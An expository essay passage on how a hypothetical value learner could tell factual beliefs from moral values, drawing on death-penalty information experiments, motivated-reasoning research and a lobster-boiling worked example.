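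Varying the facts of a case within each culture is more informative than comparing verdicts on a single act. In a 2016 study, H. Clark Barrett and colleagues told people in ten societies stories in which someone did harm either on purpose or by accident, and found that the difference mattered much more in some societies than in others. Participants in every society heard about both kinds of harm, so the researchers could measure how much each group cared about intentions, not just how severely it judged. They still had to assume that people everywhere believed what the stories said about intentions.

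### Questions for Ana and Ben

A value learner could combine these tests in a short sequence of questions. Ana and Ben both say that boiling a lobster alive is permissible, with a benefit of 20. The learner asks each of them how likely lobsters are to feel pain. It then asks how large the benefit would have to be to make boiling permissible in four different cases:

| Question | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
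| How likely is it that lobsters feel pain? | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Smallest benefit that would justify boiling an ordinary lobster | 5 | 5 |
| The same, for a lobster that certainly feels pain | 100 | 10 |
| The same, for a rabbit that certainly feels the same pain | 100 | 10 |
| The same, for a lobster that certainly feels nothing | 0 | 0 |

Ana's answer rises above the actual benefit of 20 when the pain becomes certain, so better information could change her verdict. Ben's answer stays below 20, so his verdict does not depend on whether lobsters feel pain.

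The question about the rabbit shows whether Ben's attitude is specific to lobsters. If he answers 10, he gives little weight to this pain in either animal. If he answers 100, he gives it much less weight in lobsters, and the learner should ask why. He might say that a lobster's pain must be faint and over in a second, even though the pain in the question was the same for both animals. The learner can then ask about a lobster whose pain is as strong as the rabbit's and lasts as long, and check whether he accepts that description. If his answer rises to 100, he disagreed with Ana partly because of a belief about lobsters, and his informed verdict may be "wrong" after all. If it stays at 10, he and Ana probably have a genuine value difference.

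The case of the painless lobster tests the list of things that matter. An answer of 8 instead of 0 would mean the person objects to something besides pain, perhaps killing an animal or what the act suggests about the cook. If someone says that no benefit would be enough, even for the painless lobster, the learner should stop treating the verdict as a weighing of harms against benefits, but it can still ask which facts would make the act acceptable.

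After each case, the learner should ask Ana how likely she thought the pain was, in case she did not accept the stipulation. It should ask for her reasons only at the end, so that she doesn't adjust her later answers to fit them. It could also spread the questions over several weeks, as Royzman and his co-authors did.

Even careful answers to these questions are partly predictions. Ana has never believed that a lobster in her kitchen was suffering. When she says she would need a benefit of 100 to justify the suffering, she is predicting how she would judge if she believed the lobster was suffering, and she may be wrong.

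## What happens to moral verdicts when people receive accurate information

Researchers can check predictions like Ana's by changing what people believe. In an *information experiment*, they give accurate information to a randomly chosen group of participants, then compare that group's verdicts with those of the other participants. If the information changes both a belief and the verdict, the verdict probably depended on that belief.

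Researchers have tested verdicts on the death penalty in roughly this way for fifty years. The issue suits these tests because people disagree about facts, such as whether executions deter murder, as well as values, such as whether murderers deserve to die. It also remains divisive. In a May 2025 Gallup poll reported by the Death Penalty Information Center, 56 percent of Americans said the death penalty is morally acceptable.

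### Marshall's conjectures

In *Furman v. Georgia*, the US Supreme Court struck down Georgia's system of capital punishment as cruel and unusual. Justice Thurgood Marshall (1972) argued that opinion polls could not show whether the public found the death penalty acceptable. He thought the test should be whether people would accept it if they were "fully informed" about its aims and drawbacks. He didn't require informed people to be rational, and wrote that the test depended on their predictable emotional reactions.

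Later researchers turned his opinion into three hypotheses:

1. Americans know almost nothing about capital punishment.
2. If they were fully informed, they would reject it.
3. Information has little or no effect on people who support it as retribution, meaning that they think murderers deserve to die.

The third goes further than Marshall. He worried that a desire for retribution might influence people's moral views, but he could not believe that Americans would "ever knowingly support purposeless vengeance".

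Marshall thought the facts would almost surely convince the average citizen that the death penalty was unwise, but he was less sure they would convince citizens that it was morally reprehensible. Someone who learns that executing a prisoner costs more than lifelong imprisonment may want to abolish executions and still think that murderers deserve them. If researchers ask only whether people favour the death penalty, they will record a change of mind even though this person's moral verdict is the same.

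After 1972, Congress and many states passed new death penalty laws. In his 1976 dissent in *Gregg v. Georgia*, Marshall considered these laws relevant but not conclusive, since the public was still uninformed. So no vote or poll of uninformed people could refute his conjecture.

The experiments depend on accurate facts about the death penalty, but the most important one, whether it deters murder, is less settled than many experimenters assumed. Marshall wrote that the death penalty deters murder no better than life imprisonment. The University of Florida's *Experts Agree* (1997) describes a survey of 67 current and former presidents of criminology societies, in which the sociologists Michael Radelet and Ronald Akers found overwhelming agreement with him. But in 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that existing studies could not determine whether the death penalty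 raises the murder rate, lowers it or leaves it the same. It is therefore accurate to say that nobody has shown that executions deter murder, which is a weaker claim than saying they don't.

### Essays and courses

Sarat and Vidmar (1976) ran the first test, reported in *Public Opinion, the Death Penalty, and the Eighth Amendment*. According to *Executing the Innocent* (Clarke, Lambert and Whitt, 2001), Sarat and Vidmar gave 181 randomly chosen residents of Amherst, Massachusetts, one of four essays. One essay criticised the evidence for deterrence. Another covered discrimination, botched executions and the psychological effects of years on death row. A third combined the two, and the fourth had nothing to do with the death penalty. Support for the death penalty fell substantially among people who read about it, but most of them did not become opponents. Those who strongly endorsed retribution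 hardly changed their views.

Spending an hour on a short essay doesn't make anyone fully informed. In 1981 Neil Vidmar and Tony Dittenhoffer gave Canadian students a 3,500-word essay, further reading and group discussions. Support for the death penalty fell from about half of the students to 24 percent, with 71 percent opposed afterwards. This is the most dramatic result in the early research, but the study had only 39 participants.

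Other researchers used whole university courses to inform people. Bohm, Clark and Aveni (1991), in *Knowledge and death penalty opinion*, followed 190 students in Alabama through a 40-hour course on the death penalty and compared them with 82 students taking other courses. Support fell modestly among those who took the course, and most of them still favoured the death penalty at the end. Among supporters in two of the classes, opinions changed significantly in those who scored low on a list of retributive statements, but not in those who scored high. This fits the third hypothesis, but a significant change in one group and a non-significant change in another don't establish that the groups differ. The students had also chosen the course themselves, so this was not a true information experiment.

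Cochran and Chamlin (2005), in *Can Information Change Public Opinion?*, found a different result when they studied 70 students in a six-week course in Florida, without a comparison group. As students learned more, their attitudes tended to move in the direction Marshall expected. Retributivists were no more resistant to change than other students.

In a third course, death penalty supporters did not change their opinions, whether they scored high or low on retribution. Lee, Bohm and Pazzani (2014), in *Knowledge And Death Penalty Opinion*, counted this as strong support for the third hypothesis because the retributivists had not changed their opinions. But the hypothesis is interesting only if retributivists change their opinions less than other people do, and this result shows no such difference.

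Even when a course changes students' views, the change may not last. Bohm and Vogel (2004), in *More than ten years after*, found that support for the death penalty fell after a course but had returned to its original level two to three years later. Perhaps the students forgot the facts, in which case their verdicts could still have rested on them. Or perhaps the course had changed their answers in some other way, for example by surrounding them with critics of the death penalty. (Marla Sandys found no such return in a class of 23 students, but she followed them for only about a year.)

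### Asking for a reason and then removing it

A much easier method is to ask death penalty supporters what they would think if the facts were different. Ellsworth and Ross (1983), in *Public Opinion and Capital Punishment*, surveyed 500 people in Northern California, of whom 58.8 percent supported the death penalty. Most respondents said their view would stay the same even if they were wrong about deterrence. They also tended to endorse every reason that fitted their view. Ellsworth and Ross concluded that people's attitudes did not come from reasoned beliefs and might be an emotional reflection of how they saw themselves ideologically.

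When Gallup asked Americans a similar question in 1991, support for the death penalty fell from 76 to 52 percent, so about two thirds of supporters would have kept their view. Like Ellsworth and Ross's survey, the poll suggests that deterrence makes no difference to most supporters, but it also suggests that deterrence matters to a large minority.

People's answers about whether different facts would change their verdict are hard to interpret when they have just given their reasons for it. Suppose a survey asks why someone supports the death penalty and then whether they would still support it if it had no deterrent effect. Someone who chose "retribution" has no reason to reconsider, while someone who chose "deterrence" will look inconsistent unless they withdraw their support. The order of the questions can therefore make retributivists look stubborn and others look open to evidence, even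 if neither group picked the reason that matters most to them. Watamura, Ioku and Mukai (2023), in *Examining the differential effects of information about the death penalty*, raise this objection to Ellsworth and Ross's survey and to a later Japanese one.

The objection weakens the comparison between retributivists and others more than it weakens Ellsworth and Ross's main result. Pressure to be consistent should have led people who cited deterrence to say they would change their minds, yet most respondents said they would not.

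### Four experiments in Japan

Watamura and colleagues reduced the problem by asking people for their reasons two weeks before giving them any information. They asked 8,000 Japanese adults from an online panel a single question. 44.5 percent wanted to keep the death penalty as retribution, 26.8 percent as a deterrent and 12 percent for some other reason. The researchers excluded the remaining 16.7 percent, who wanted to abolish it or chose none of the options.

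They then drew 1,840 supporters at random for four experiments, whose hypotheses and methods they had registered in advance. Nobody took part in more than one. In each experiment some people received information critical of the death penalty and others did not, and everyone then rated their agreement with the death penalty for murderers on a four-point scale. After excluding people who failed attention checks or had no opinion, the researchers obtained these results:

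| Information | People analysed | Effect on support | Difference between retributivists and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| An essay saying that executions don't deter crime | 236 | None detected (0.06, p = 0.27) | None detected (0.01, p = 0.88) |
| The story of a man imprisoned for nine years after a false arrest | 236 | Lower (0.24, p < 0.01) | None detected (0.01, p = 0.85) |
| "4.1% of murder convictions are false" | 247 | Lower (0.19, p < 0.01) | None detected (0.09, p = 0.11) |
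| A false conviction rate of 0.027%, 1% or 4.1% | 454 | Higher at 1% (0.22, p < 0.01) and 4.1% (0.13, p = 0.02) | Only at 0.027% (0.09, p = 0.05) |

The effect sizes are standardised regression coefficients, shown here without their signs. Since about half the people in each of the first three experiments received the critical information, an effect of 0.24 means that the two groups' average attitudes differed by roughly half a standard deviation. That is a sizeable change for one short story. (The number of people in the second experiment is uncertain, because the men and women reported add up to 199.)

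In the first three experiments, retributivists changed their views about as much as other supporters of the death penalty, but they differed in how strongly they supported it to begin with. The third hypothesis may have seemed plausible partly because strong support is easy to mistake for resistance to evidence.

But with only about 60 people in each group, the experiments could have missed a fairly large difference. The analysis also adjusted for empathy towards criminals, which participants seem to have reported after reading the text. If the story of the wrongly imprisoned man increased their empathy, this adjustment would hide part of the story's effect.

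The fourth experiment is hard to reconcile with the third, because the same figure of 4.1 percent, presented in the same way, lowered support in the third and raised it in the fourth. In the fourth experiment, the researchers estimated that support among non-retributivists rose from 60 percent with no information to 75 percent at the highest rate, and among retributivists from 79 to 88 percent. Watamura and colleagues suggest a boomerang effect, in which people who feel that someone is trying to change their mind become more attached to their view. But they did not measure whether participants found the rates high or low, so they could not test this explanation.

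Their result for the lowest rate, 0.027 percent, is also inconsistent. They report that this rate weakened non-retributivists' support, yet they estimate that the group's support rose from 60 to 66 percent. Relying heavily on the fourth experiment would be a mistake until someone repeats it.

### Whether the stated reason was the real one

The essay on deterrence did not change the answers of either the retributivists or the people who cited deterrence. This is what one would expect of the retributivists, given their stated reason. But if the others' verdicts had depended on deterrence, the essay should have changed their answers. The result suggests that deterrence may not have mattered much to them, and Watamura and colleagues note that people may cite deterrence after the fact to justify a wish for retribution.

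There are more ordinary explanations too. The researchers had cut the essay from about 1,500 words to 464, and its title referred to American research, which may not have impressed Japanese readers. The non-retributivists also included people who had cited neither retribution nor deterrence. These people made up 31 percent of the pool, and if they ignored the essay, they would have diluted any effect on the rest.

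In the experiments on false convictions, people who change their minds about the death penalty on learning of wrongful convictions can still be retributivists, as Clarke and colleagues explain. Retributivists hold that the guilty deserve to die, so their support for an actual system of executions depends on whether the people it executes are guilty. Evidence of wrongful convictions can therefore change their verdict on the system, even though their principle may not depend on any facts about consequences.

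The two earliest tests of the third hypothesis could not have shown this, because Sarat and Vidmar's essays did not mention innocent people and Ellsworth and Ross gave their respondents no information about exonerations. Clarke and colleagues ran a small pilot study with an essay about innocence. Most participants became somewhat less supportive of the death penalty, although few changed dramatically. The researchers believed that many participants were retributivists, but the sample was not random.

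Another survey they describe shows how widely people share the underlying value. Of 286 people in and around the University of Arizona, 40 percent supported the death penalty, but more than 90 percent thought it wrong to execute someone with a "serious possibility" of being innocent, so at least three quarters of the supporters must have agreed. Supporters and opponents could disagree partly because they have different beliefs about how often courts convict the wrong person.

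Disagreement about the death penalty could also come from different views about how many mistakes are tolerable. In Ellsworth and Ross's survey, about 46 percent of the death penalty's supporters already believed that innocent people had been executed, compared with 69 percent of opponents. Telling those supporters that mistakes happen would tell them nothing new. They might still be wrong about the number, and an American experiment by Wu (2021) suggests that the number matters. A false conviction rate of 4.1 percent reduced support for the death penalty, while a rate of 1 percent had no detectable effect.

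The university courses are less informative about people's reasons because they covered many facts at once. Bohm and colleagues' students studied deterrence, cost, inequality, religion, retribution and innocence. A retributivist who changed their mind after such a course could have done so because of the material on innocence, and could still have been entirely sincere in giving retribution as the reason for their original view.

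Most of these researchers also assumed that accurate information should reduce support for the death penalty. Kennedy-Kollar and Mandery (2010), in *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and its Antithesis*, gave each of 187 students information either for or against it. Only the initial opponents changed significantly, becoming less opposed. This suggests that some opponents' verdicts also rest on factual beliefs, such as the belief that executions bring no benefit. Supporters may not have based their verdicts on the facts presented, or may have found those facts unconvincing.

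We can't tell from the study what any of these students would think with accurate information, because the researchers deliberately gave them one-sided material. But the study raises a problem for a value learner that works out informed verdicts. If the learner corrects only supporters' false beliefs, or only opponents', it can produce agreement by choosing which facts to mention.

### Other moral and political issues

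Experiments on other issues have more often measured the belief and the verdict separately. In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (2015), Ilyana Kuziemko, Michael Norton and colleagues gave Americans accurate information about income inequality. People became much more concerned about inequality, but their support for most taxes and transfers to reduce it hardly changed. The exception was the estate tax. Support for it doubled when the researchers told people how small a share of those who die leave enough money to owe it.

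The contrast is useful because the participants' values were presumably much the same in both cases. A false belief about who pays the estate tax directly affects whether the tax seems fair, but a belief about inequality affects support for a policy only if the person also thinks the policy will help. The researchers found that low trust in government could partly explain why the effects were small. Someone may come to see inequality as a serious problem but still oppose a new programme because they expect the government to waste the money. That expectation is also a factual belief, which the experiment did not change.

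Immigration is a clearer case of beliefs changing without verdicts changing. Most Americans overestimate how many immigrants live in the country. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (2019), by Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin, reports seven experiments that corrected this mistake. People's estimates became more accurate, but their attitudes to immigration barely changed. For most of them, the verdict evidently did not depend on the size of the immigrant population, although it may have depended on beliefs about crime, wages or culture that the researchers did not correct.

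According to *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026), recent work suggests that people typically move in the direction of the evidence when they receive information about political issues, whereas much of the classic literature doubted that facts could change political attitudes. Among the paper's examples is a 2025 study by Michael Stagnaro and Eran Amsalem, who found that information could change attitudes to policy.

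### Conversations with AI systems

In a conversation, people can say what they believe and why, so a reply can address their specific factual mistakes, which an essay writer would have to guess. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested this approach in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). About 2,200 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. Some then discussed it with the language model GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to change their minds using evidence, while others talked to the model about something unrelated.

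The three-round conversations about the theory reduced people's belief in it by about 20 percent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. The 2026 study of Republicans' beliefs about elections also reports a substantial and durable change, so lasting corrections are possible even on a subject closely tied to party loyalty.

Beliefs of this kind often support moral verdicts. Someone who thinks officials stole an election may approve of extreme measures to overturn it, and might stop approving after learning that nobody stole it. But Costello and his colleagues tried to change beliefs about what had happened, and the drop in those beliefs doesn't show how much related moral verdicts would change. The immigration experiments give reason not to assume that they would. Two months is also short compared with the two to three years after which Bohm and Vogel's students had returned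 to their old views.

Conversation is useful to a value learner mainly because it can deal with one belief at a time. The system could ask a supporter of the death penalty for their reasons, correct a mistake about deterrence, check that the person accepts the correction, and ask for the verdict again before moving on to cost or the risk of executing innocent people. A changed verdict would still be ambiguous, because an AI system that is good at presenting evidence may also be good at persuading people without it.

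### Why a verdict may stay the same

The lobster example shows why an unchanged verdict doesn't prove a genuine value difference. It also shows how researchers could learn more from the same experiment.

Suppose researchers tell Ana and Ben a fact about lobsters' nerves that raises each person's credence that lobsters feel pain by 0.1. Each rates how acceptable it is to boil a lobster, and the rating equals the benefit, which is 20, minus the expected harm.

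| | Credence before and after | Rating before and after | Change in rating | Verdict afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.05, then 0.15 | 15, then 5 | −10 | permissible |
| Ben | 0.5, then 0.6 | 15, then 14 | −1 | permissible |

Neither verdict changes. If the researchers recorded only verdicts, they might conclude that the pain of lobsters matters little to either person. In fact the information was too weak to take Ana past the credence of 0.2 at which she switches. The ratings reveal the difference, because the weight a person gives to pain is the fall in their rating divided by the rise in their credence:

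Ana: 10 / 0.1 = 100

Ben: 1 / 0.1 = 10

The calculation requires a measure of belief as well as of the verdict. If Ana thinks the researchers are lying, her credence stays at 0.05 and her rating at 15, so we learn nothing about her values. If a study records only the unchanged rating, we can't tell whether she disbelieved the researchers or is indifferent to pain. This is why it matters that Watamura and colleagues did not check what participants thought of the false conviction rates.

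It also requires the information to affect the rating only by changing that one belief. Suppose the researchers add a vivid description of a lobster struggling in the pot, and the description upsets Ben enough to lower his rating by another 4 points. They would then calculate his weight as 5 / 0.1, or 50, even though it was 10 before he read the description. The story of the wrongly imprisoned man has the same problem. Readers may have learned from it that courts make mistakes, or they may have come to care more about the victims of mistakes they already knew about.

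Averages can also hide differences between individuals. In a group with equal numbers of Anas and Bens, the average rating would fall by 5.5, implying a weight of 55 that nobody in the group has. To learn about individuals, researchers need each person's belief and rating before and after the information, although asking beforehand brings back some of the pressure to be consistent.

Finally, a verdict may survive a correction because another reason is enough to support it. Someone might believe both that executions deter murder and that they cost less than life imprisonment, and consider either a sufficient reason to keep the death penalty. Correcting one belief would not change their verdict, just as the surgeon who feared opiates would have withheld them even after learning that newborns feel pain. This may be common, since Ellsworth and Ross found that people tend to endorse every reason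 on their own side.

Researchers can test whether a verdict rests on two factual beliefs together by dividing people into four groups and correcting neither belief in the first group, only one belief in each of the next two, and both in the last. If support falls only in the last group, the verdict rests on the two beliefs together. Sarat and Vidmar's four essays already had this structure. But the method works only for reasons people already held before the experiment, and someone determined to keep a verdict may find a new factual belief to support it as soon as the old one is corrected.

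## When values shape the facts people believe

Someone who answers every correction with a new factual belief and keeps the same verdict isn't deriving the verdict from those beliefs. People's values can influence what they believe, but the models that infer beliefs and values together mostly ignore this because they treat the two as separate inputs. A *motivated belief* is a factual belief that someone holds partly because it fits a moral view they already have. It may be true or false, and the person often doesn't notice why they hold it.

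Some premises that sound factual contain values, which also violates the assumption that beliefs and values are separate inputs. For example, people can agree on all the biology and still disagree about whether a fetus is a person.

### Moral views and expected consequences

Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, ran three studies to test whether people's moral views of an act influence what they expect it to bring about. According to Pacific Standard's *Red ‘Facts,’ Blue ‘Facts’*, one was a survey of 1,567 visitors to a website about moral psychology. It covered capital punishment, forceful interrogation of suspected terrorists, embryonic stem cell research and teaching teenagers about condoms. On scales from 1 to 7, people rated how wrong each practice was, and how far they thought it wrong even if it achieved its aims. They then answered questions about its likely costs and benefits.

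On all four issues, the more strongly people thought a practice was wrong even if it worked, the less they expected it to work and the more harm they expected from it. People who thought condom education was wrong even if it prevented pregnancy and disease tended to think condoms were less effective at preventing them. They were also more likely to think that promoting condoms encourages teenagers to have sex. *What is right is right* (Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, 2018) describes the correlations between moral opinions and factual beliefs as moderate to strong.

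This pattern is strange if we take the answers literally. Someone who thinks torture is wrong whatever its consequences could consistently say that it works. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, stress how few people acknowledged such a trade-off. They found the same pattern in judgments about vegetarianism, marijuana, same-sex marriage and several other issues. It even appeared when people judged a man who pushes someone off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley. Those who found the push inherently wrong also thought it less likely to stop the trolley and more painful for the victim.

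These correlations don't show whether the moral verdict or the factual belief came first. People may condemn the death penalty because they think it fails to deter murder. Asking whether it would be wrong "even if it worked" should exclude such people, but only if they accept the supposition that it works. The students who heard about Julie and Mark often didn't accept what they were asked to suppose.

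Liu and Ditto therefore ran an experiment in which they measured people's moral and factual beliefs about capital punishment, gave each person one of two essays, and measured the beliefs again. One essay argued that the death penalty is inherently moral and the other that it is inherently immoral. Neither mentioned deterrence, wrongful convictions or any other cost or benefit. People who read the essay against the death penalty came to see it as more immoral and to expect more costs, such as executions of innocent people, and fewer benefits. Those who read the essay in favour moved the opposite way in both their moral and factual beliefs.

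This reverses the design of the information experiments on the death penalty, which supplied facts and measured verdicts. Both kinds of influence can operate in the same person. Liu and colleagues think people adjust their beliefs, feelings and judgments until they fit together, and that beliefs about costs and benefits change the most because moral intuitions are hard to change. If so, a verdict may rest on a belief the person adopted to support it.

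The link between moral and factual beliefs was stronger in people with strong moral convictions, in people who considered themselves well informed, and in conservatives. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Motivated consequentialist reasoning* points out that the political difference was modest, and the link was significant among liberals too. The result for people who considered themselves well informed matters more to a value learner, which might give extra weight to knowledgeable judges, as Rawls did, because people's own opinions of how much they know are a poor way to identify such judges.

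### Reminding people of their values

An essay might change someone's values as well as their beliefs. Barron, Becker and Huck (2025), in *Motivated political reasoning*, used the gentler method of asking people about values they already had. Their experiment, run in January 2020 with 1,863 participants chosen to represent the US population, covered migration, animal welfare, gender equality, abortion, prostitution and same-sex marriage. For each issue, the researchers paired a moral statement with a factual one on which there was no clear scientific consensus. For example, they paired "People should be allowed to migrate freely between countries" with the claim that all countries benefit economically from the free movement of labour.

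The main comparison involved 760 people. About half rated the six moral statements before judging how likely the factual ones were to be true, and the rest judged only the factual ones. The two groups' beliefs were almost the same overall (p = 0.09). The researchers had also predicted that the spread of beliefs would grow most on the issues where people's values differed most, but it did not.

The result changed when the researchers divided people by politics. They scored each factual belief from 1 to 5, with higher scores for beliefs that support values typical of the left. People on the left scored 0.27 higher than people on the right when neither group had rated the moral statements, and 0.47 higher when both had. Rating the statements had moved the left up by about 0.08 and the right down by about 0.12, so the shifts nearly cancelled out in the overall average. Rating the statements also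 widened the gap between Democrats and Republicans, and between Hillary Clinton voters and Donald Trump voters.

So merely thinking about a moral question can pull people's factual beliefs towards those of their political side. The shifts are small, though, and the researchers had registered the prediction in advance but not the exact analysis that confirmed it. They also didn't pay participants for accurate answers, so some may have given the answer that suited their side without quite believing it. The amounts people gave to related charities at the end hardly changed.

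Another limit on what a value learner can infer from the experiment is that the people who judged only the factual statements never reported their values. The researchers therefore could not check whether each person's beliefs moved towards that person's own values. They could see only that beliefs moved towards those typical of the person's political camp, and they suspect that conformity with the group explains this.

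Barron and colleagues also tested whether money distorts beliefs. For each issue, participants divided three dollars between themselves and a charity, and one of the six decisions was carried out. Most learned of this only after stating their beliefs, but a group of 377 saw the donation questions on the same screen as the belief questions. They could have made it easier to keep the money by deciding, for instance, that animals feel little pain. Their beliefs and values did not differ detectably from those of people who had not known about the donations. Another 363 people knew that a stranger would see their answers before deciding how much to give, and this did not widen the gap between left and right.

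The researchers conclude that values can distort beliefs more strongly than financial incentives do. They may be right, but three dollars is a weak temptation, and many people gave less than one dollar even when they had no chance to prepare an excuse. Some people may also have played down the cause to excuse keeping the money while others talked it up to feel better about giving, leaving the average unchanged.

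### The minds of animals people eat

One of the pairs in that experiment is close to the lobster example. The moral statement was "It is wrong to eat animals" and the factual one was "Animals feel less pain than humans". Factual beliefs aligned with moral values in all six areas, so people who objected to eating animals tended to doubt that animals feel less pain. Their belief about pain may be a cause of their objection or a result of it.

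In *Don't Mind Meat?* (2012), Brock Bastian, Steve Loughnan and colleagues studied how eating meat affects what people believe about animals' minds. They reasoned that most people like meat but are reluctant to harm beings with minds, and that people can relieve this conflict by attributing less of a mind to the animals, which psychologists call *mind denial*. In the first of three studies, people attributed fewer mental capacities to animals they considered suitable for eating. In the second, meat eaters did so more when the researchers reminded them that producing meat makes animals suffer. In the third, people attributed less of a mind to food animals when they expected to eat meat shortly afterwards.

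The first result could arise without motivated reasoning, since people might avoid eating the animals they believe have the richest minds. The third is harder to explain this way, because expecting to eat a meal provides no evidence about what a cow can feel. If mind denial extends to lobsters, beliefs about what lobsters can feel are especially likely to be motivated among people who eat them, who are also the people who most often judge whether boiling them is wrong.

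### Reading the same evidence differently

People on opposite sides of a moral dispute often interpret the same evidence in opposite ways. This looks like motivated reasoning, but it can happen when nobody's wishes play any part. Suppose two people both give lobsters a 0.5 chance of feeling pain, and both read a short report of an experiment in which lobsters struggled in hot water. One of them thinks such a report has a probability of 0.8 if lobsters feel pain and 0.2 if they don't. By Bayes' rule, the reader's new credence is

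(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The other reader knows that a campaign group published the report and that the group always leads with its best evidence. If lobsters felt pain, this reader would expect the group to have found something more convincing than struggling. So they give the report's evidence a probability of 0.2 if lobsters feel pain and 0.8 if they don't, and their credence that lobsters feel pain falls to 0.2. Both readers reasoned correctly from what they already knew. If the second reader likes lobster, an observer could easily mistake this reasoning for wishful thinking.

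Different background knowledge can explain many of the correlations between people's values and beliefs, since people with different values tend to read different newspapers and trust different experts. It explains less of Liu and Ditto's essay experiment, because the same people changed their factual beliefs after reading essays that contained no facts about consequences. Readers might still treat the essays as indirect evidence, reasoning that a policy is more likely to do damage if thoughtful people condemn it. The essays may also have reminded readers of things they already knew, such as news stories about wrongful convictions. Barron and colleagues suggest that thinking about a value may similarly affect their participants' beliefs by distorting what they retrieve from memory.

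The economist Michael Thaler designed a test in which background knowledge should make no difference. He asked people factual questions with numerical answers, and had them give an estimate that they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message that the answer was higher than their estimate, or that it was lower. The message came either from a source that always told the truth or from one that always told a falsehood, and they had to judge which. For a message of "higher", the probabilities are:

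if the source is truthful: P(the answer is higher) = 1/2

if the source is false: P(the answer is lower) = 1/2

In a study published in 2024, Thaler showed people messages that were equally likely to come from either of two sources. Such a message shouldn't change anyone's opinion of its source, whatever they knew beforehand, yet people trusted messages more when the content favored their political party. Different background knowledge can't explain this disagreement, so some motivated reasoning is involved.

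People don't always regard a motivated belief as a mistake. In *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, Cusimano and Lombrozo (2020) report three studies of what people think others ought to believe, for example when the evidence suggests that a friend has committed a crime. Participants required less evidence for beliefs that were morally good to hold than for morally risky ones. Sometimes they treated a belief's moral value as a reason in itself to hold it, and recommended believing something the evidence did not support.

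Many people would presumably deny that their values shape their factual beliefs. Cusimano and Lombrozo cite an earlier survey in which 78 percent of participants agreed with statements such as that justifying their beliefs with rational arguments and evidence is important to them. Still, a value learner shouldn't assume that someone who thinks well of a friend out of loyalty would want that belief corrected. There seems to be much less reason for this caution when someone thinks lobsters have little mental life because they like eating them, since few people would call appetite a moral reason.

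### Blame and causation

Moral views also influence judgments about what caused something and whether anyone intended it. In an experiment by Mark Alicke (1992), which Liu and colleagues describe, a young man speeding home is involved in a traffic accident. In one version he wants to hide an anniversary present from his parents, and in the other a vial of cocaine. People considered him more of a cause of the accident when he wanted to hide the cocaine.

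The philosopher Joshua Knobe found something similar for intentions in 2003. In his story, a company chairman approves a plan that will raise profits and, as a side effect, harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about the environment. Most people, 82 percent, said he harmed it intentionally. When the side effect helped the environment and he cared just as little, only 23 percent said he helped it intentionally.

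Moral reactions can influence even very general beliefs. Cory Clark and colleagues (2014) found that students who believed a classmate had cheated in an exam expressed a stronger belief in free will than students who had not heard of any cheating. One student's cheating is almost no evidence about whether human beings in general can act freely, but people who want to blame someone have a motive to believe that they can.

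A value learner could interpret Alicke's result in several ways. People may have inferred that a man with cocaine in the car was driving more recklessly, an ordinary factual inference. They may instead have disliked him, wanted to blame him, and adjusted their belief about causation to fit, which would make it a motivated belief. Or perhaps people who say someone caused an accident partly mean that he is at fault, in which case "cause" is not a purely factual term and they have no false belief to correct. Knobe leans towards this last kind of explanation and has called human beings "moralizing creatures through and through".

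### Words that carry a moral judgment

Smyth argues that many apparently factual disagreements are partly moral. In the abortion debate, all sides seem to agree that killing a person is seriously wrong, but they disagree about whether a fetus is a person. People usually answer this apparently factual question partly by how they think others ought to treat a fetus. Smyth calls "person" a *covertly moral* concept, meaning that it sounds descriptive but people apply it according to their moral views. If we explain a moral disagreement by a disagreement over such a concept, we are therefore explaining it by another moral disagreement.

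Smyth thinks "human" often works in the same way. Historians have collected many statements by racists and antisemites that their victims were less than human, and a value learner might record these as false beliefs about the victims' capacities. Smyth's main example is the twelfth-century French abbot Peter the Venerable, who wrote that he doubted whether a Jew could be human and called Jews brute beasts. Peter was addressing Jews and was angry that they would not believe what he told them, so Smyth concludes that he can't really have thought they lacked the intellectual capacities that distinguish people from animals. The non-moral belief behind his insult, that Jews deny the divinity of Jesus, was true, but he differed from us in how he judged people for that denial.

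The example is less clear than Smyth suggests. In the same treatise, Peter explains his doubt by saying that a Jew does not yield to human reason, which sounds like a belief about a capacity. But his evidence seems to have been that Christian arguments had not convinced Jews. He may have condemned them first and formed the belief about their minds as a result, so the passage could contain a motivated belief as well as a term with a hidden moral meaning.

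One reply to Smyth is that we can often split such terms into a descriptive part and an evaluative part. He accepts that "human" can have a purely non-moral definition, but says that people who denied others' humanity were not using that definition. This is a good answer to a philosopher who wants to explain what Peter meant, but a value learner can question the judge. Suppose two people disagree about whether a fetus is a person at twelve weeks. The learner can ask them what they think the fetus's brain can do, whether it can feel pain and whether it could survive outside the womb. If they give the same answers and still disagree about the word "person", they probably differ in values. If they disagree about whether the fetus can feel pain, they have a factual disagreement that may affect their verdicts.

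The same method can be tried on three words that people often use in moral verdicts:

| Word | Questions about the facts | What may remain open |
|---|---|---|
| "suffers" | Does the lobster have unpleasant experiences? How intense are they, and how long do they last? | Whether they are serious enough to call suffering |
| "harms" | What happens to the lobster, and what would have happened to it otherwise? | Which changes make its life worse, for example whether a painless early death does |
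| "caused" | Would the accident have happened if the man had driven more slowly or stayed at home? | Which of the many conditions the accident depended on deserves to be called its cause |

"Suffers" is the easiest word to separate into a factual part and a value part. Whether a lobster has unpleasant experiences is a factual question, even if nobody can yet answer it with confidence. But someone who says "lobsters don't suffer" may mean that they feel a kind of pain that doesn't count. The learner would then mistake someone like Ben, who gives the pain little weight, for someone like Ana, who doubts that it exists. Asking about the intensity and duration of any pain should reveal the difference.

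"Harms" is harder, because deciding whether a being is worse off requires some view of what is good for it. Two people might agree that a lobster died instantly, felt nothing and would otherwise have lived another twenty years, and still disagree about whether killing it harmed it. No further fact about the lobster would settle this. The learner should record what each person thinks happened and treat the remaining disagreement as one about values.

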